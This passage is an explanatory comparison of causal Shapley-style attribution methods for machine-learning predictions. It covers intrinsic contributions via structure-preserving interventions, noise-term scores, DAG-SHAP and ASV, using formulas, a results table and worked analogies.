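*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* takes the idea of a feature's own part further. It starts from each variable's mechanism, written as a structural equation. Substituting these equations into one another turns the target into a function of the noise terms alone:

$$X_n=F_n(N_1,\dots,N_n).$$

The intrinsic contribution of feature j is the uncertainty that disappears when we learn its noise term, given that we already know the noise terms in a set T:

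$$\psi(X_n\mid N_T)-\psi(X_n\mid N_j,N_T).$$

The uncertainty ψ can be variance or entropy. A Shapley average over the sets T removes the dependence on order. The result describes a whole population, whereas DAG-SHAP explains one prediction.

Noise terms are usually unobservable, but the paper gives them a practical meaning through "structure-preserving interventions". Once a feature's causes have taken their values, such an intervention draws a new noise value at random and sets the feature to the result of its usual equation. The feature still responds to its causes, whereas an ordinary intervention cuts that link.

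The paper explains the difference with an example in which three authors write a document in turn, each adding a section before passing the document on. The third author's intrinsic contribution is the third section. But the third author could also have rewritten the first two, so an ordinary intervention gives that author the most influence. Similarly, the driver of a money transporter could steal the cash, yet few people would list the driver among the factors behind a bank's revenue unless thefts were a real possibility.

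We can apply the same idea to a single prediction by using the noise terms as the players in a Shapley calculation (worked here, with the score of X₁ first):

| Method | Larger of two | Product | Shop sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.42, 0.42 | 0.13, 0.63 |
| ASV | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.33, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.5 |
| DAG-SHAP | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.42, 0.42 | 0.25, 0.5 |
| Noise terms | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.33 | 0.38, 0.38 |

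Noise terms have no required order, so they share each interaction equally. In the shop example, visitors and the buying share now get equal credit. In the product example, X₁ ranks above X₂, as Sun and colleagues think it should, while DAG-SHAP gives a tie. The noise scores also have all four of Sun and colleagues' properties. An exact copy of a feature inserted into the graph has no noise of its own, so it scores zero and leaves the other scores unchanged.

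DAG-SHAP needs the graph, with no hidden common causes, and the distribution of each feature given its direct causes. Noise scores also need the structural equations, which the graph and the data do not determine. Sun and colleagues reject intrinsic contributions for their purpose for this reason, and for many datasets they are right. A common workaround is to assume that noise is added to a feature's expected value. This makes the noise easy to calculate, but the assumption may be wrong.

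*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions* defends the dependence on equations with an example from encryption. Someone encrypts a text by combining each bit with a random secret key. Without the key, the text and its encrypted version look unrelated, but the text contributed to the result. If the text is one random bit, its intrinsic contribution is half a bit of entropy. If the encrypted bit were instead an unrelated coin toss, the data would look the same, but the text's contribution would be zero. DAG-SHAP would give the text zero in both cases, which avoids guessing the mechanism but misses the text's contribution when it really was encrypted.

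For the linear chain from season to temperature, noise scores, DAG-SHAP and ASV all give season 2 and temperature 4. If a score should credit each variable only with its own part, this settles the dispute between ASV and causal Shapley values in favour of the upstream cause, which keeps its total effect. But requiring exogeneity presupposes this answer without justifying it. A planner who could return the day to its average temperature would lower the prediction by 6 units, not the 4 credited to temperature, and the three authors' example treats that kind of influence as equally valid.
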